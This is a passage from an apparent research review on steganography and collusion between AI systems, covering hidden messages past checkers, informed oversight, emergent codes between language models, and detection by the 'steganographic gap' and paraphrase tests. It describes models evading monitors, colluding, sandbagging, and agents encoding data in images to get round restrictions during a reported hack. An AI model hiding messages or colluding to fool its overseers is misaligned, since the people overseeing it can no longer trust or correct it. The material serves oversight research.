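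The statistical test has a different problem. It penalizes pictures mostly at random. To discourage encoding, training has to detect a difference of $eP$ between the average penalties for pictures with and without a message, and the 30% false alarm rate makes both averages fluctuate. It would take about 420 billion pictures of each kind for the difference to equal one standard deviation of the noise. A larger penalty doesn't help, because it increases the difference and the noise in the same proportion.

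Heavy penalties also make an uncertain generator overly cautious. Saunders imagines a generator choosing between analysing Shakespeare and analysing an obscure blog post. It might accidentally repeat one of the many people who have written about Shakespeare, so it picks the blog post even if an essay on Shakespeare would be more valuable.

### A colluding checker

A colluding checker could let bad outputs through without hidden messages by approving everything. A message lets it choose which outputs to approve, which matters if people inspect some of the approved outputs.

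Suppose that 500 of a generator's 10,000 outputs are flawed, and that people re-examine 100 approved outputs at random. If the checker approves everything, they have a 99.4% chance of finding at least one flawed output. If the generator instead uses hidden messages to mark the ten flawed outputs that matter most to the scheme, and the checker approves those and rejects the other 490, that chance falls to about 10%. To raise it to 95%, people would have to inspect about a quarter of everything the checker approved. A capable checker might pick the ten without a message if it could see all the flaws and knew which mattered. The message helps when only the generator knows where the flaws are or which ones matter, for example because it has concealed a weakness in a long computer program.

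Spot checks catch only the bad approvals that a person can recognise as bad on inspection. A picture whose only fault is that it carries a hidden message to an outsider will pass human inspection, just as it passed the checker's.

*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) shows that collusion is much easier to recognise once its result is visible. In one task, some AI agents on a committee conspire to vote for a particular target. The paper compares detection methods by AUROC, the probability that a detector finds a random case of collusion more suspicious than a random honest case (0.5 is guessing). Flagging every committee in which anyone voted for the target scores 0.990. This rule can't be applied before the vote, and without the vote the scores of two language models acting as judges drop from 0.97 to 0.67. The paper presents this as a flaw in how researchers evaluate detectors, since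 successful collusion by definition includes those votes. The rule also requires knowing the target, which people doing spot checks usually would not know. In a second task, agents review changes to a program, and honest reviewers approve some of them too. Flagging approvals there catches only 15% of collusion when at most 1% of honest cases may be flagged.

Economists have studied the same arrangement among people. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) models shareholders who rely on an auditor to report on a manager, who can bribe the auditor. Harsher punishments make this problem worse because the manager would pay up to the full amount of a fine to avoid it. If the fine rises from 100 to 1,000, so does the largest bribe the manager would offer, and the shareholders must spend more to keep the auditor honest. Kofman and Lawarree find that maximum deterrence is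 undesirable even when audits cost nothing and punishments have no upper limit. The best contract may include random audits by outsiders, who are expensive but never collude.

An AI generator may have nothing to bribe a checker with, but the warning about penalties still applies if the colluding checker decides when to impose them. Human inspections take that decision away from the checker. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends making some inspections random, because AI systems could otherwise learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

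### Paying for explanations

If the generator knows something that the checker doesn't, the checker could reward the generator for revealing it. Taylor and colleagues credit Christiano with the idea of training a generator to produce a report along with each output. For example, a plagiarised story would come with a list of the works it copies, even though the list lowers the story's score.

The obvious way to pay for this is to have the generator maximise

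$$B + \lambda \cdot \text{Info}$$

where Info measures how much the explanation tells the checker and $\lambda$ is the price of information. Suppose that a picture earns 10 if the checker believes it is clean and 0 if the checker learns that it contains a message. An outsider adds 1 for every message, and a full confession counts as 4 units of information. A clean picture has nothing to confess.

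| The generator's choice | Total at $\lambda = 1$ | Total at $\lambda = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Clean picture | 10 | 10 |
| Encoded picture, no confession | 11 | 11 |
| Encoded picture, full confession | 5 | 21 |

The generator hides messages whether the reward for confessing is low or high, but it only confesses when the reward is high. Clean pictures never earn more than encoded ones, whatever the size of that reward. Without the outsider, clean and encoded pictures earn the same when the reward is low, but encoding and confessing still earns more when it is high. The commenter under the Arbital entry describes the general problem. A system that chooses an action and is also rewarded for information about it will choose actions that are rich in information.

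Christiano also considered separate objectives, with the output chosen to maximise $B$ and the explanation chosen to maximise Info. The generator then has no reason to do wrong in order to confess it. But the part that chooses the output still gets less reward when an explanation exposes a fault, so it benefits from faults that are hard to explain. It could encode a message with a fresh key and erase the key before the explaining part can report it. The explaining part may also have a reason to lie. If the checker accepts one-time pads as evidence, it will end up rewarding false confessions backed by made-up pads. An honest report that nothing is hidden gets little reward, because it has no short proof.

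Taylor and colleagues also do not know what form a report should take. A list of sources exposes plagiarism and a key exposes a hidden message, but the generator might commit a third kind of offence that nobody thought of. The report would have to be open-ended enough to reveal all three.

In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders suggests rewarding explanations only if they are new to the checker. The checker scores each output before reading its explanation, but has access to all earlier explanations. The first time the generator explains a deceptive output, it receives the full score for both the output and the explanation. If it tries the same trick again, the checker recognises it and rewards neither. Since the generator treats each output as a separate episode, it has no incentive to withhold an explanation so that it can reuse the trick later.

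Saunders notes several drawbacks. The generator gets a high reward for each type of explanation only once, which makes training harder. For a time, it may be able to carry out a deception but not yet explain it. The method also doesn't help if an explanation reveals nothing about other cases. This can happen with hidden messages. A generator that encrypts a message with an outsider's public key can prove that a picture contains the message by revealing the text and the random numbers it used to encrypt it. The checker repeats the encryption and gets the same string that is in the picture. But this doesn't help it with the next picture, for which the generator will use new random numbers.

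In *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight*, Saunders describes a small experiment for studying the problem. A generator has to rewrite some data so that nobody can infer a sensitive fact from it. It gets a higher reward when the checker fails to predict the fact, and it is also rewarded for hiding the fact where its own decoding network can find it. This decoder can serve as the explanation, because running it shows the checker how much it missed. The generator gives the checker a copy of the decoder with as much random noise added as it likes, and the amount of noise indicates how honest it is being. Saunders expected the generator to look for representations that it could decode and the checker could not.

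### Later views of informed oversight

In 2016 Taylor and colleagues distinguished informed oversight from *scalable oversight*, which then meant training AI systems when human feedback is expensive. Informed oversight concerned systems that might deceive their checkers even if feedback was cheap. Scalable oversight now covers most of both problems. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) defines it as the problem of accurately supervising training on tasks too complex for people to understand and verify directly.

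Christiano came to think that the checker must know everything the generator knows about how good its output is. A related problem is how to make a model reveal what it knows. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a model that predicts what cameras will show if someone carries out a plan. Some plans look good only because they involve tampering with the cameras. The model "knows" about the tampering, but a person who sees only the predicted pictures does not.

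*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves two limits on solving this problem with feedback. In its setup, a model answers questions and an evaluator rewards the answers it believes are true. An honest model reports its own best guess, while an "evaluation simulator" reports the evaluator's best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the model can learn to predict, every sufficiently capable model becomes an evaluation simulator. Even without mistakes during training, the model may become one if the evaluator would make mistakes in some other situation and the training method does not favor any one of the models that do equally well.

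Suppose developers ask the generator whether its picture contains a hidden message. If messages are rare, the checker's best guess is always "no", so it rewards "no" even when that is false, and the generator learns to say "no" every time. The developers could avoid such mistakes by training on pictures in which they hid the messages themselves. But the generator would then earn full reward whether it reported every message or only those the developers know about, and the second policy would leave out any message the generator hid itself. The theorem for perfect feedback does not estimate how likely the bad outcome is. It covers only training that depends on the model's behaviour, so it doesn't rule out methods that read the model's internal computation.

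*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to use the information the model has by training it under evaluators of varying quality and telling it how good each one is. At deployment, the model is supposed to act as if an ideal evaluator were watching. Hidden messages are difficult for this approach because weak and strong evaluators without the key give encoded and clean pictures the same average score, so training gives the model no trend to extend to an ideal evaluator.

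## Where a shared key could come from, and what trained systems do

Every proof that a hidden message is undetectable assumes that the receiver has a secret the checker lacks. A company that watermarks its own pictures creates and stores the key. A trained AI system would have to get a key from somewhere, and the checker might get it from the same place. This matters most when the checker is a copy of the generator's own model, because the copy starts with everything the generator learned in training.

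Motwani and colleagues distinguish a model's global knowledge, stored in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), from its local knowledge, which is in its input. A checker built from the same model as the generator has the same global knowledge, but it has the generator's local knowledge only if the developers pass it on.

| Source of the secret | Would a checker built from the same model have it? |
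|---|---|
| A key that a person puts in the generator's input | Only if developers give it that input |
| A key that a person trains into the weights | Yes, if it has the weights from after that training |
| An outsider's public key | Yes, but the public key doesn't decrypt anything |
| Tendencies that come from common training | Yes |
| A convention that each side guesses | It can guess as well as the receiver can |
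| Experience from earlier exchanges | Only if developers give it the record |
| A key agreed during a conversation | No, even with the full record |

The parties need to agree on more than a key. For every kind of steganography that Motwani and colleagues list, the parties must know which features of the output carry the message and how to encode and decode it. For methods with security proofs, they must also know the generator's sampling temperature, which controls how random its choices are.

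### Keys from people and published keys

A person can give the generator a key by putting it in a prompt or a file that the generator reads. A 128-bit key is only 32 hexadecimal characters long. A checker that sees only the outputs will not have the key, even if it is an exact copy of the generator. Developers who keep the generator's inputs can search them for keys and try any they find on past outputs.

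Training a key into the weights keeps it out of the prompts but puts it in every later copy of the model. A checker made from such a copy might be unable to state the key, but developers could still ask it to decode suspicious outputs as the receiver would.

An outsider's public key helps the checker least, because no copy of the generator contains the private key. But this arrangement works only if the generator connects that particular key with a request for hidden messages and the outsider can collect the outputs.

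### Common training

Models with the same weights share tendencies that nobody wrote down, and some of these can pass from one copy to another through data that looks meaningless. Researchers call this transfer subliminal learning. To study how it works, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They removed any output that contained anything but numbers, trained a "student", another copy of the model, on 10,000 of the lists, and asked it about its favourite animal.

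When the animal was a wolf, the student's answers mentioned wolves up to 50.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% before training. But the rate was this high only when the student was tested with the same opening instructions it had seen in training. Without them, it mentioned wolves 12.9% of the time. The effect also disappeared when the researchers trained all of the student's weights instead of a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to transmit behaviour. But their evidence comes from models with public weights, and earlier researchers found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, whose fine-tuning procedure is not public.

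The teacher in these experiments did not deliberately encode a message, so the result is closer to an accidental leak. A checker with the same weights can also act as the receiver, because developers can train a copy of the model on the suspicious data and see whether its preferences change.

A model may also be better than others at recovering messages it hid itself. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave three language models the same 158 texts with hidden messages and the rule for encoding them. Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash, which had written 153 of the texts, recovered 157 messages. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini recovered 19, and Anthropic's Claude-Haiku-4.5 recovered one. The rule didn't specify how the code should appear in the text, and Gemini used a pattern that the other two usually missed.

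That pattern could not replace a secret key, because a short explanation revealed much of it. In a test with 72 of Gemini's texts, instructions for extracting the hidden symbols increased the number of messages Claude-Haiku-4.5 got right from 5 to 57, and the number GPT-5.4-mini got right from 16 to 30.

### Guessed conventions

Two AI systems could arrive at the same code without agreeing on it beforehand, by each choosing an obvious one. Such a choice is called a focal point, or Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling. For example, two people who have to meet in a strange city without having agreed on a place may both go to the main railway station.

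In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked separate copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to match four values with four sentences about the weather. Senders and receivers both favoured the order from clear skies to thunderstorms. A receiver with no experience of the sender got every value right when the sender used this order and every value wrong when it used a conflicting one.

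In *How does Fable 5.1 hide messages in images?*, Kezin, 13ryanC and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to hide 50 short messages in drawings without telling it how. It used the same style of code in 33 of the drawings, and 23 of those 33 showed a skyline at night. A new session of Fable, which saw only the finished drawings, read 39 of the messages. According to Dellinger (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Hid a Secret Message in the Stars*, OpenAI's Astra read 44, so Fable had no advantage in reading its own drawings.

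The researchers told both models to look for a message and let them use programming tools. Dellinger mentions a user who needed fairly leading prompts before either model found the message in an example picture. A checker can therefore miss a message that it could read if someone asked it to look.

If the checker is a copy of the same model and does look, a guessed convention cannot favour the receiver. Suppose that the model picks convention $i$ with probability $p_i$, and that the most popular one has probability $p_{\max}$. A generator and a receiver that choose independently agree with probability

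$$\sum_i p_i^2 \le p_{\max} \sum_i p_i = p_{\max}$$

A checker that always tries the most popular convention finds the generator's choice with probability $p_{\max}$, so it does at least as well as the receiver. With three conventions at 60%, 30% and 10%, the receiver succeeds 46% of the time and the checker 60%. The receiver could also always try the most popular convention, but it would then only match the checker. If the generator chooses a random 128-bit key instead, both the checker and the receiver are almost certain to fail, because two independent choices agree with probability $2^{-128}$.

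*Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* found this difficulty in practice. Language models that had to plan an undetectable system for a partner they couldn't consult often chose the same general method, but the estimated rate of agreement on every necessary detail was zero. (The estimate came from 100 plans per model and condition, and the paper warns that a larger sample might have turned up some matches.)

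### Keys agreed in conversation

Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2026 that two AI agents with no shared secret can agree on a key within an ordinary-looking conversation without a passive checker detecting it. The proof assumes that enough of their messages leave some real freedom of choice and that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Both agents must follow the same procedure. It can be public because the secret comes from random choices they make during the conversation, so the limit on guessed conventions doesn't apply.

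This requires messages in both directions, so a generator that only sends cat pictures and receives nothing back from the receiver cannot agree on a key this way.

### CycleGAN

Experiments are needed to determine whether trained systems use any of these possibilities. They can show that a system hides messages on request, that hiding emerges without a request because training or feedback rewards it, or that a hidden message is cryptographically undetectable. None of these findings implies another. A model can follow an instruction to hide a message and still produce one that any suspicious reader would find, and a signal that emerges in training can be equally easy to find.

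The classic example of emergent hiding is CycleGAN, an image translator from 2017. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. One network, $F$, turned photographs into maps, and another, $G$, turned maps into photographs. Training rewarded them for results that looked like real maps and photographs, as judged by two further networks. It also rewarded them for getting back to where they started, by penalising

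$$\|G(F(x)) - x\| + \|F(G(y)) - y\|$$

for a photograph $x$ and a map $y$.

A map does not show the colour of a roof or the position of every tree, so many photographs correspond to the same map. What the map visibly shows is therefore not enough to reconstruct the original photograph perfectly. Yet the trained networks could turn a new photograph into a map and back with almost no loss. In one case they restored a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the roof was plain grey on the map. $F$ had stored the missing details in the map as a faint variation between nearby pixels, and $G$ had learned to read it.

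$F$ corresponds to the generator, $G$ to the receiver, and the network that judged the maps to the checker. $F$ and $G$ developed their code by training together, without being given a key. Chu and colleagues found that the changes needed to make $G$ produce a chosen photograph got smaller as training went on. A checker with a copy of $G$ could read the code by running $G$.

The signal was easy to detect and to destroy. Increasing the contrast locally made it visible in parts of the map that looked empty, while a real map treated the same way showed nothing comparable. Random noise with a standard deviation of 3 levels out of 256 damaged the reconstruction almost as much as any amount of noise could. Saving the map as a JPEG also ruined the reconstruction. The hiding worked only because nothing in training pushed the checker to reject a map with a faint pattern in it.

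CycleGAN's training directly rewarded the generator for what the receiver could reconstruct. Taylor's cat generator gets no reward when someone reads a message in its pictures, so the same pressure to encode information would have to come from elsewhere, such as a later AI system that trains with the generator and shares its reward.

### Signals between language models

Mathew and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, produced hidden collusion between language models by rewarding its results. As Dineen and colleagues describe the work, one version adjusted the models' weights. The other kept the weights fixed while separate "learner" models studied labelled examples and rewrote the acting models' instructions. The colluding models did not need to be told to hide messages, because hiding them helped with the task. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought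 under process supervision* reports that models can also learn to encode parts of their written reasoning when training penalises its visible content.

Dineen and colleagues tested whether a hidden channel could form without training or an outside learner. In their main experiment, a sender working for a security company knows which of four network connections is malicious and has been told to keep this confidential. It writes a summary of a public report, and a receiver working for a customer then chooses one connection to block. Both learn whether the choice was right, and the sender also sees which connection the receiver chose. A monitor reads every summary beforehand and blocks any that appear to disclose the answer, including through coded messages.

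Each of five models played the sender in ten games of 60 rounds. GPT-5.6 Sol was both the receiver and the monitor in every game. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, and a blocked message counted as a failure.

| Sender | Messages delivered at the end | Receiver correct at the end |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100% | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.4% | 21.9% |
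| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 3.8% |

When Sol was the sender, the same model also served as monitor and receiver. The monitor still approved every final summary, and the receiver almost always identified the malicious connection. Unlike the monitor, the receiver had experience of earlier rounds. When Dineen and colleagues gave the same summaries to a receiver without that history, its accuracy fell to 26.2%. With only the latest eight rounds, the receiver was still right 95.6% of the time. Anwar and colleagues' "steganographic gap" measures this sort of difference between what a receiver and an outsider can get from a message.

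To confirm that the information was in the wording, Dineen and colleagues replaced summaries with others that the sender had written for a different connection. The receiver followed the replacement in all 160 cases they tried. Some differences were very small, such as the same statement about the investigating team with the words reordered.

The receiver's experience works like a key, but it is much weaker than 128 random bits because it can be reconstructed from a record of earlier messages and the secret values they stood for. In a simpler version of the experiment, the sender chose among four ready-made sentences. Dineen and colleagues worked out a code from the last messages and their values, and it decoded messages from the fourth round more accurately than the receiver had at the time. A checker with the same kind of record could also work out the code. The monitor in the main experiment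 had neither the earlier messages nor the values, and judged each summary on its own.

The design also gave the sender a strong incentive to leak, since the team could beat 25% only if the sender revealed information it had been told to protect. The results show that language models can develop a hidden channel when their task rewards one, even if another model rewords every message. They do not show how often this happens in ordinary work, where two agents can usually succeed without sharing confidential information.

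### Hiding on request

In 2024, Motwani and colleagues found that language models had limited ability to hide messages, although GPT-4 was much better at it than its predecessors. In 2025, Zolkowski and colleagues asked frontier models to hide messages with and without a ready-made code, and published the results as *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs*. In an October 2026 test by Kezin and colleagues, Fable devised its own codes, and a reader without decoding instructions recovered most of its messages.

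Such experiments often count a message as hidden only if a second model can read it back. Tailor and colleagues show that this test misses some successes. They collected 7,200 texts, 400 for each combination of three models and six encoding rules. Since they knew which message each text was supposed to contain, they could also write programs to search for it directly.

The programs could reconstruct the message from 168 texts where the receiving model had failed to recover it. In 706 texts, the message was present in patterns of word lengths or first letters that the instructions had not specified. Gemini-3.5-Flash wrote 675 of these, or 28% of its texts, compared with 23 for Claude-Haiku-4.5 and 8 for GPT-5.4-mini. These matches are unlikely to be coincidence, because the same search found none in 1,500 texts paired with unrelated messages.

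With one of the rules, Gemini recovered 331 of its own 400 messages, although the first version of the search program had found none of them. Tailor and colleagues discovered the extra patterns by studying the texts afterwards, and they may have missed others. A message may therefore be present even when neither a program nor a second model finds it.

A model may also recover a hidden message without decoding all of it. Tailor and colleagues took 58 texts whose hidden messages Gemini had recovered correctly and changed one letter of each message. Gemini returned the original message 44 times and the altered one only four times, apparently because it had inferred the likely message from part of the code. When they replaced the whole message, Gemini recovered the new one in 48 of 49 cases.

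These experiments measure whether a message gets through, which is weak evidence of whether a checker would notice it. Fable's pictures passed for ordinary drawings, but two models read most of the messages once told to look for them.

### Undetectable hiding

*Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, when researchers asked it to, used ordinary programming tools to build working steganography systems of a provably undetectable type. The researchers did only a few runs, and the guarantee holds only if the code is correct and the parameters are large enough, as with the image watermark. Because software did the cryptography, the model was not constrained by the limits on what a network can compute internally.

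Hiding messages on request is common in current models. Hiding has also emerged without being requested in CycleGAN and between language models, in setups that rewarded passing information. Cryptographically undetectable hiding has occurred on request, between parties assumed to share a key. None of these experiments produced an undetectable message that nobody had asked for.

### How remote the threat is

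Some evidence still supports Christiano's 2016 judgement that the steganography example was implausible in itself. The signals that emerged without being requested were weak by cryptographic standards, since a contrast filter exposed one and a record of past messages could expose another. Models that had to guess each other's plans did not agree on an undetectable system. Subliminal learning, which might have given copies of a model a private channel, often disappears when the opening instructions change.

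However, Motwani and colleagues found that the ability to hide messages was growing faster than the ability of equally capable models to oversee them. In Dineen and colleagues' experiment, Sol and Terra formed a channel in every game, while Luna's receiver could only guess. Opus 5 succeeded in three games out of ten, and the monitor stopped nearly all of Sonnet 5's final messages. These results suggest that some models may have crossed a threshold, but five senders are too few to establish one, and they differed in more than capability.

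Agents have also coordinated without permission outside such experiments. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concerns an incident that summer in which OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Messages on such a board are not necessarily steganography, but Dellinger adds that the agents had encoded information in images to get around restrictions on what they could do. This is closer to steganography, though getting data past a restriction is much easier than getting it past a checker that looks for encoded images.

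In 2016 the threat seemed remote because no AI system could hide messages well. Agents with programming tools now can, so the remaining reason to consider the threat remote is that a generator usually has no key and no reason to use one. This is fairly reassuring for a system that draws single pictures for a score and never interacts with a receiver, but less so for agents that work together for weeks, because they share files that could hold a key, exchange enough messages to develop a code, and receive feedback on whether they succeeded together.

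## Detecting a message by its effects or from inside the generator

The argument that a more capable checker still cannot detect hidden messages assumes that the checker sees only outputs, but developers often have access to more. They may be able to watch what the suspected receiver does with a message, and if they run the generator, they can also examine its computation. Encoded outputs that match clean ones perfectly can still change the receiver's behaviour, and the generator must have the message before it can hide it.

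### No clean sample of AI reasoning

Watching a message's effects is especially useful for the reasoning that language models write before they answer, because the usual statistical tests have nothing to compare it with. Developers of an image generator may have pictures they know contain no hidden messages, but Anwar and colleagues point out that to collect a clean sample of reasoning, developers would already have to know which pieces contain hidden content. Another model's reasoning is a poor substitute, because normal reasoning varies a lot between models and training methods.

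Developers therefore often ask a second language model whether the reasoning looks suspicious. This check can miss good steganography, which looks ordinary, and can flag odd text that may be a harmless by-product of training. OpenAI's o3, for instance, sometimes used such unusual words in its reasoning that it is unclear whether it was encoding anything.

### The steganographic gap

People hide messages to achieve something. Simmons's prisoners want to escape, so a useful message must eventually change what Bob does. To measure this kind of effect, Anwar and colleagues give the same message to the suspected receiver and to a *sentinel*, a trusted agent of similar ability that does not know the code. They then compare how much the message helps each with a task.

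The *usable information* in a message is the improvement it makes to an agent's best average score. For the receiver this is

$$I_{\text{rec}} = U_{\text{rec}}(\text{with message}) - U_{\text{rec}}(\text{without message})$$

and $I_{\text{sen}}$ is the same quantity for the sentinel. The *steganographic gap* is the difference between them, and dividing by $I_{\text{rec}}$ gives a normalised version:

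$$\text{gap} = I_{\text{rec}} - I_{\text{sen}}, \qquad \text{normalised gap} = 1 - \frac{I_{\text{sen}}}{I_{\text{rec}}}$$

When both $I_{\text{rec}}$ and the gap are positive, the normalised gap is the share of the message's usefulness that only the receiver can get.

Suppose the task is to pick the correct door out of two, and both agents are right 50% of the time without the message. With it, the receiver is right 90% of the time and the sentinel 60%. Then $I_{\text{rec}} = 0.4$ and $I_{\text{sen}} = 0.1$, so the gap is 0.3 and the normalised gap is 0.75. Over 100 messages, a difference of 30 percentage points is about five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

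A generator that rarely hides anything is much harder to catch this way. If only one message in 100 is encoded and the others leave both agents at 60%, the average difference drops to 0.3 percentage points. Developers would need about half a million messages for that difference to reach three standard errors.

In the experiment by Dineen and colleagues, a channel formed between copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Using the messages, the experienced receiver did 73.8 percentage points better than guessing, while a receiver without the history did only 1.2 points better, a normalised gap of 0.98.

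### Tests with simple codes

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on codes they had planted themselves, because they considered current models' steganographic abilities too limited. In these tests, the model that wrote the reasoning was also the receiver.

In one test, models kept track of a coin through a series of flips and reported whether it ended on heads or tails. One version reasoned in ordinary words. Another learned to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and a third could also use "East" for heads and "West" for tails. Each version took turns as receiver and sentinel:

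| Receiver's codewords | Sentinel's codewords | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sun, East, Moon, West | None | 0.92 |
| Sun, Moon | None | 0.70 |
| Sun, East, Moon, West | Sun, Moon | 0.29 |
| Any of these sets | The same model as the receiver | About 0 |

The gap of 0.29 is 1 − 0.37/0.52, because the reasoning raised the receiver's accuracy by 52 percentage points and the sentinel's by 37. That sentinel lacked two of the codewords, and so did the one with a gap of 0.70, so the number of unknown codewords doesn't determine the gap, and developers have to measure it.

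When Anwar and colleagues made sentinels keep reasoning about the Sun-and-Moon texts, the gap shrank, and the sentinels more often worked out explicitly what the two words meant. The researchers also trained a small model to paraphrase the reasoning that used four codewords, rewarding it for closing the gap without changing the receiver's answers. The paraphrases nearly eliminated the gap by making the text useful to the sentinel.

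Another test used a version of GPT-4.1 trained to write its reasoning in a cipher that replaces pairs of letters. The model had to write a program with a backdoor, and the sentinels had to find the backdoor's secret input in the model's reasoning. The gap grew as the number of training examples rose from 2,000 to 6,000. Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 had smaller gaps than those based on GPT-5. This may be because models from the same family share tendencies that help them read each other's codes, though GPT-5 may also have been more reluctant to help.

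The gap should not be positive when anyone can read the code, and a test with loan applications confirmed this. A model summarised each application and then decided on it using only the summary. The right answer in the training data depended on whether the applicant was English or Welsh, but the model lost reward if it mentioned nationality. It learned to write about one group in a negative tone and the other in a positive one, and got about 90% of the decisions right. A rule based on the applicant's finances would have got 70%. An untrained copy of the model did as well as the trained one when it read the same summaries (both got about 88%), but it did worse without them, so it gained more from them. The normalised gap was therefore −1.

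This result also shows a limit of the method. The summaries passed on information that the training was supposed to keep out, but the gap did not reveal it because the code was public. Developers have to look for signals of that kind separately.

### Conditions for measuring the gap

To use the method, developers must be able to intercept a message, replay it to both agents, and test how each responds without letting either do anything irreversible. The message must also affect behaviour during the test, so a receiver that stores instructions and acts on them months later would show no gap.

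Written reasoning usually meets these conditions, because developers can give it to any model and run the results in isolation. Taylor's cat pictures may not meet them. If the receiver is an outsider, developers have nobody to test, and they have a similar problem if the receiver is an AI system whose key is in a file they leave out of the test.

Developers must also pick a task that the hidden information helps with. Anwar and colleagues demonstrated this with Rot13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places and leaves numbers unchanged. When they encoded solutions to maths problems, sentinels could still find the answers from the numbers, so the gap was near zero. The gap for Rot13 text was large when the task was to spot remarks such as "I am in evaluation mode". Anwar and colleagues suggest testing a range of tasks that match known threats. A trusted record of the sender's private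 information would narrow the search for suitable tasks. The length of the message matters little, since one bit about which program to sabotage can produce a larger gap than pages of irrelevant secrets.

The formula uses each agent's best possible score, which developers can only estimate. If they underestimate the sentinel's best score, they may raise a false alarm. In one experiment, loan summaries carried a code in the capitalisation of their headings. The receiver was right every time, while the sentinel was right 47.8% of the time. Part of this gap arose because the summaries were longer and more hesitant than the ones the sentinel had trained on, rather than because of the code. When the sentinel first rewrote the summaries in its own style, its accuracy rose to 65.2%, which reduced the gap from 52 to 35 percentage points.

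Developers may miss a message if they underestimate the receiver. A receiver that knows about the test could do badly on purpose (sandbagging). To avoid attracting attention, it would have to do about as well as the sentinel. Developers can make that harder by keeping the sentinel's identity secret or using several sentinels.

A positive gap does not prove intent either, because it can arise when the sentinel is less capable than the receiver. If the gap persists with stronger sentinels, a hidden code becomes the more likely explanation.

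### Perfectly undetectable messages and their effects

Anwar and colleagues argue that the gap can reveal even a perfectly undetectable message. Perfect undetectability concerns only the distribution of the outputs, not how the receiver acts on them. If pictures carry a hidden message about which door to choose, the receiver will be right more than half the time, while a sentinel without the key can only guess. The proof of undetectability still holds, but it assumes a warden who never sees what the receiver does. Developers who can test the receiver can use it as a decoder without knowing the key.

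A strong code could even make the gap easier to measure. Extra thinking time helped sentinels understand Sun and Moon, but it wouldn't help them break a pseudorandom function, so the gap would remain.

This argument has not yet been tested experimentally. The codes in these experiments were simple ciphers, codewords and habits of formatting, wording or emphasis. None was perfectly undetectable, and most would be easy to find in other ways. A test against a perfectly undetectable message would need a receiver that has a real key and can use it while performing the task.

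### Training on paraphrased reasoning

Anthropic has used another test based on effects to check whether a model's reasoning depends on its exact wording. A model might, for example, use a numbered list to record a 0 and a bulleted list to record a 1, then look back at the list later. Roger's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (2025) introduced the procedure:

1. Collect the model's reasoning on maths problems.
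2. Have another model paraphrase it.
3. Train one copy of the base model on the original reasoning and another on the paraphrases. (The base model is the model as it was before the reinforcement learning that might have taught it a code.)
4. Compare how well the two copies solve new problems.

If the copy trained on paraphrases does as well as the copy trained on the original text, the original wording probably contained nothing important. Roger used 10,000 correct solutions from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the two copies did almost equally well. The reasoning itself clearly mattered, because a weaker base model did poorly when trained to skip it or to count from 1 to 3,000 instead.

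In the discussion below the post, Roger gives a rough upper limit on how much encoded reasoning contributed. If paraphrasing broke at least 20% of any code in the wording, encoded reasoning added at most five times the small difference between the copies, or about 7 percentage points. Written reasoning as a whole added more than 50 points. Roger would be very concerned about a difference of 5 points in a later model, because encoded reasoning could then be adding up to 25 points.

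Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 repeats the test with 11,000 pieces of reasoning and a newer paraphrasing model. The two copies again did about equally well, this time on problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. In April 2026 Anthropic reported a similar result for Claude Mythos Preview.

More capable models have followed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from June, describes their reasoning as denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, rates the new model among the best at controlling what its reasoning contains, which Anthropic takes as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. The tables of contents in both documents list other tests of the reasoning, but not the paraphrase test.

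### Objections to the paraphrase test

The test assumes that paraphrasing removes the code and keeps the meaning. Anwar and colleagues checked this by training models to hide an applicant's nationality in loan summaries in six different ways. Before paraphrasing, the receiver got every decision right. They then tried a light paraphrase, with instructions adapted from Roger's, and an aggressive one that was supposed to disrupt every possible code:

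| Where the code was | Receiver correct after light paraphrase | Receiver correct after aggressive paraphrase | Sentinel correct on the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or lower case | 100% | 61% | 48% |
| Numbered or bulleted lists | 96% | 74% | 66% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% | 73% |
| Active or passive voice | 50% | 52% | 74% |
| Neutral or sceptical report | 100% | 95% | 52% |
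| Same facts presented as good or bad | 100% | 100% | 72% |

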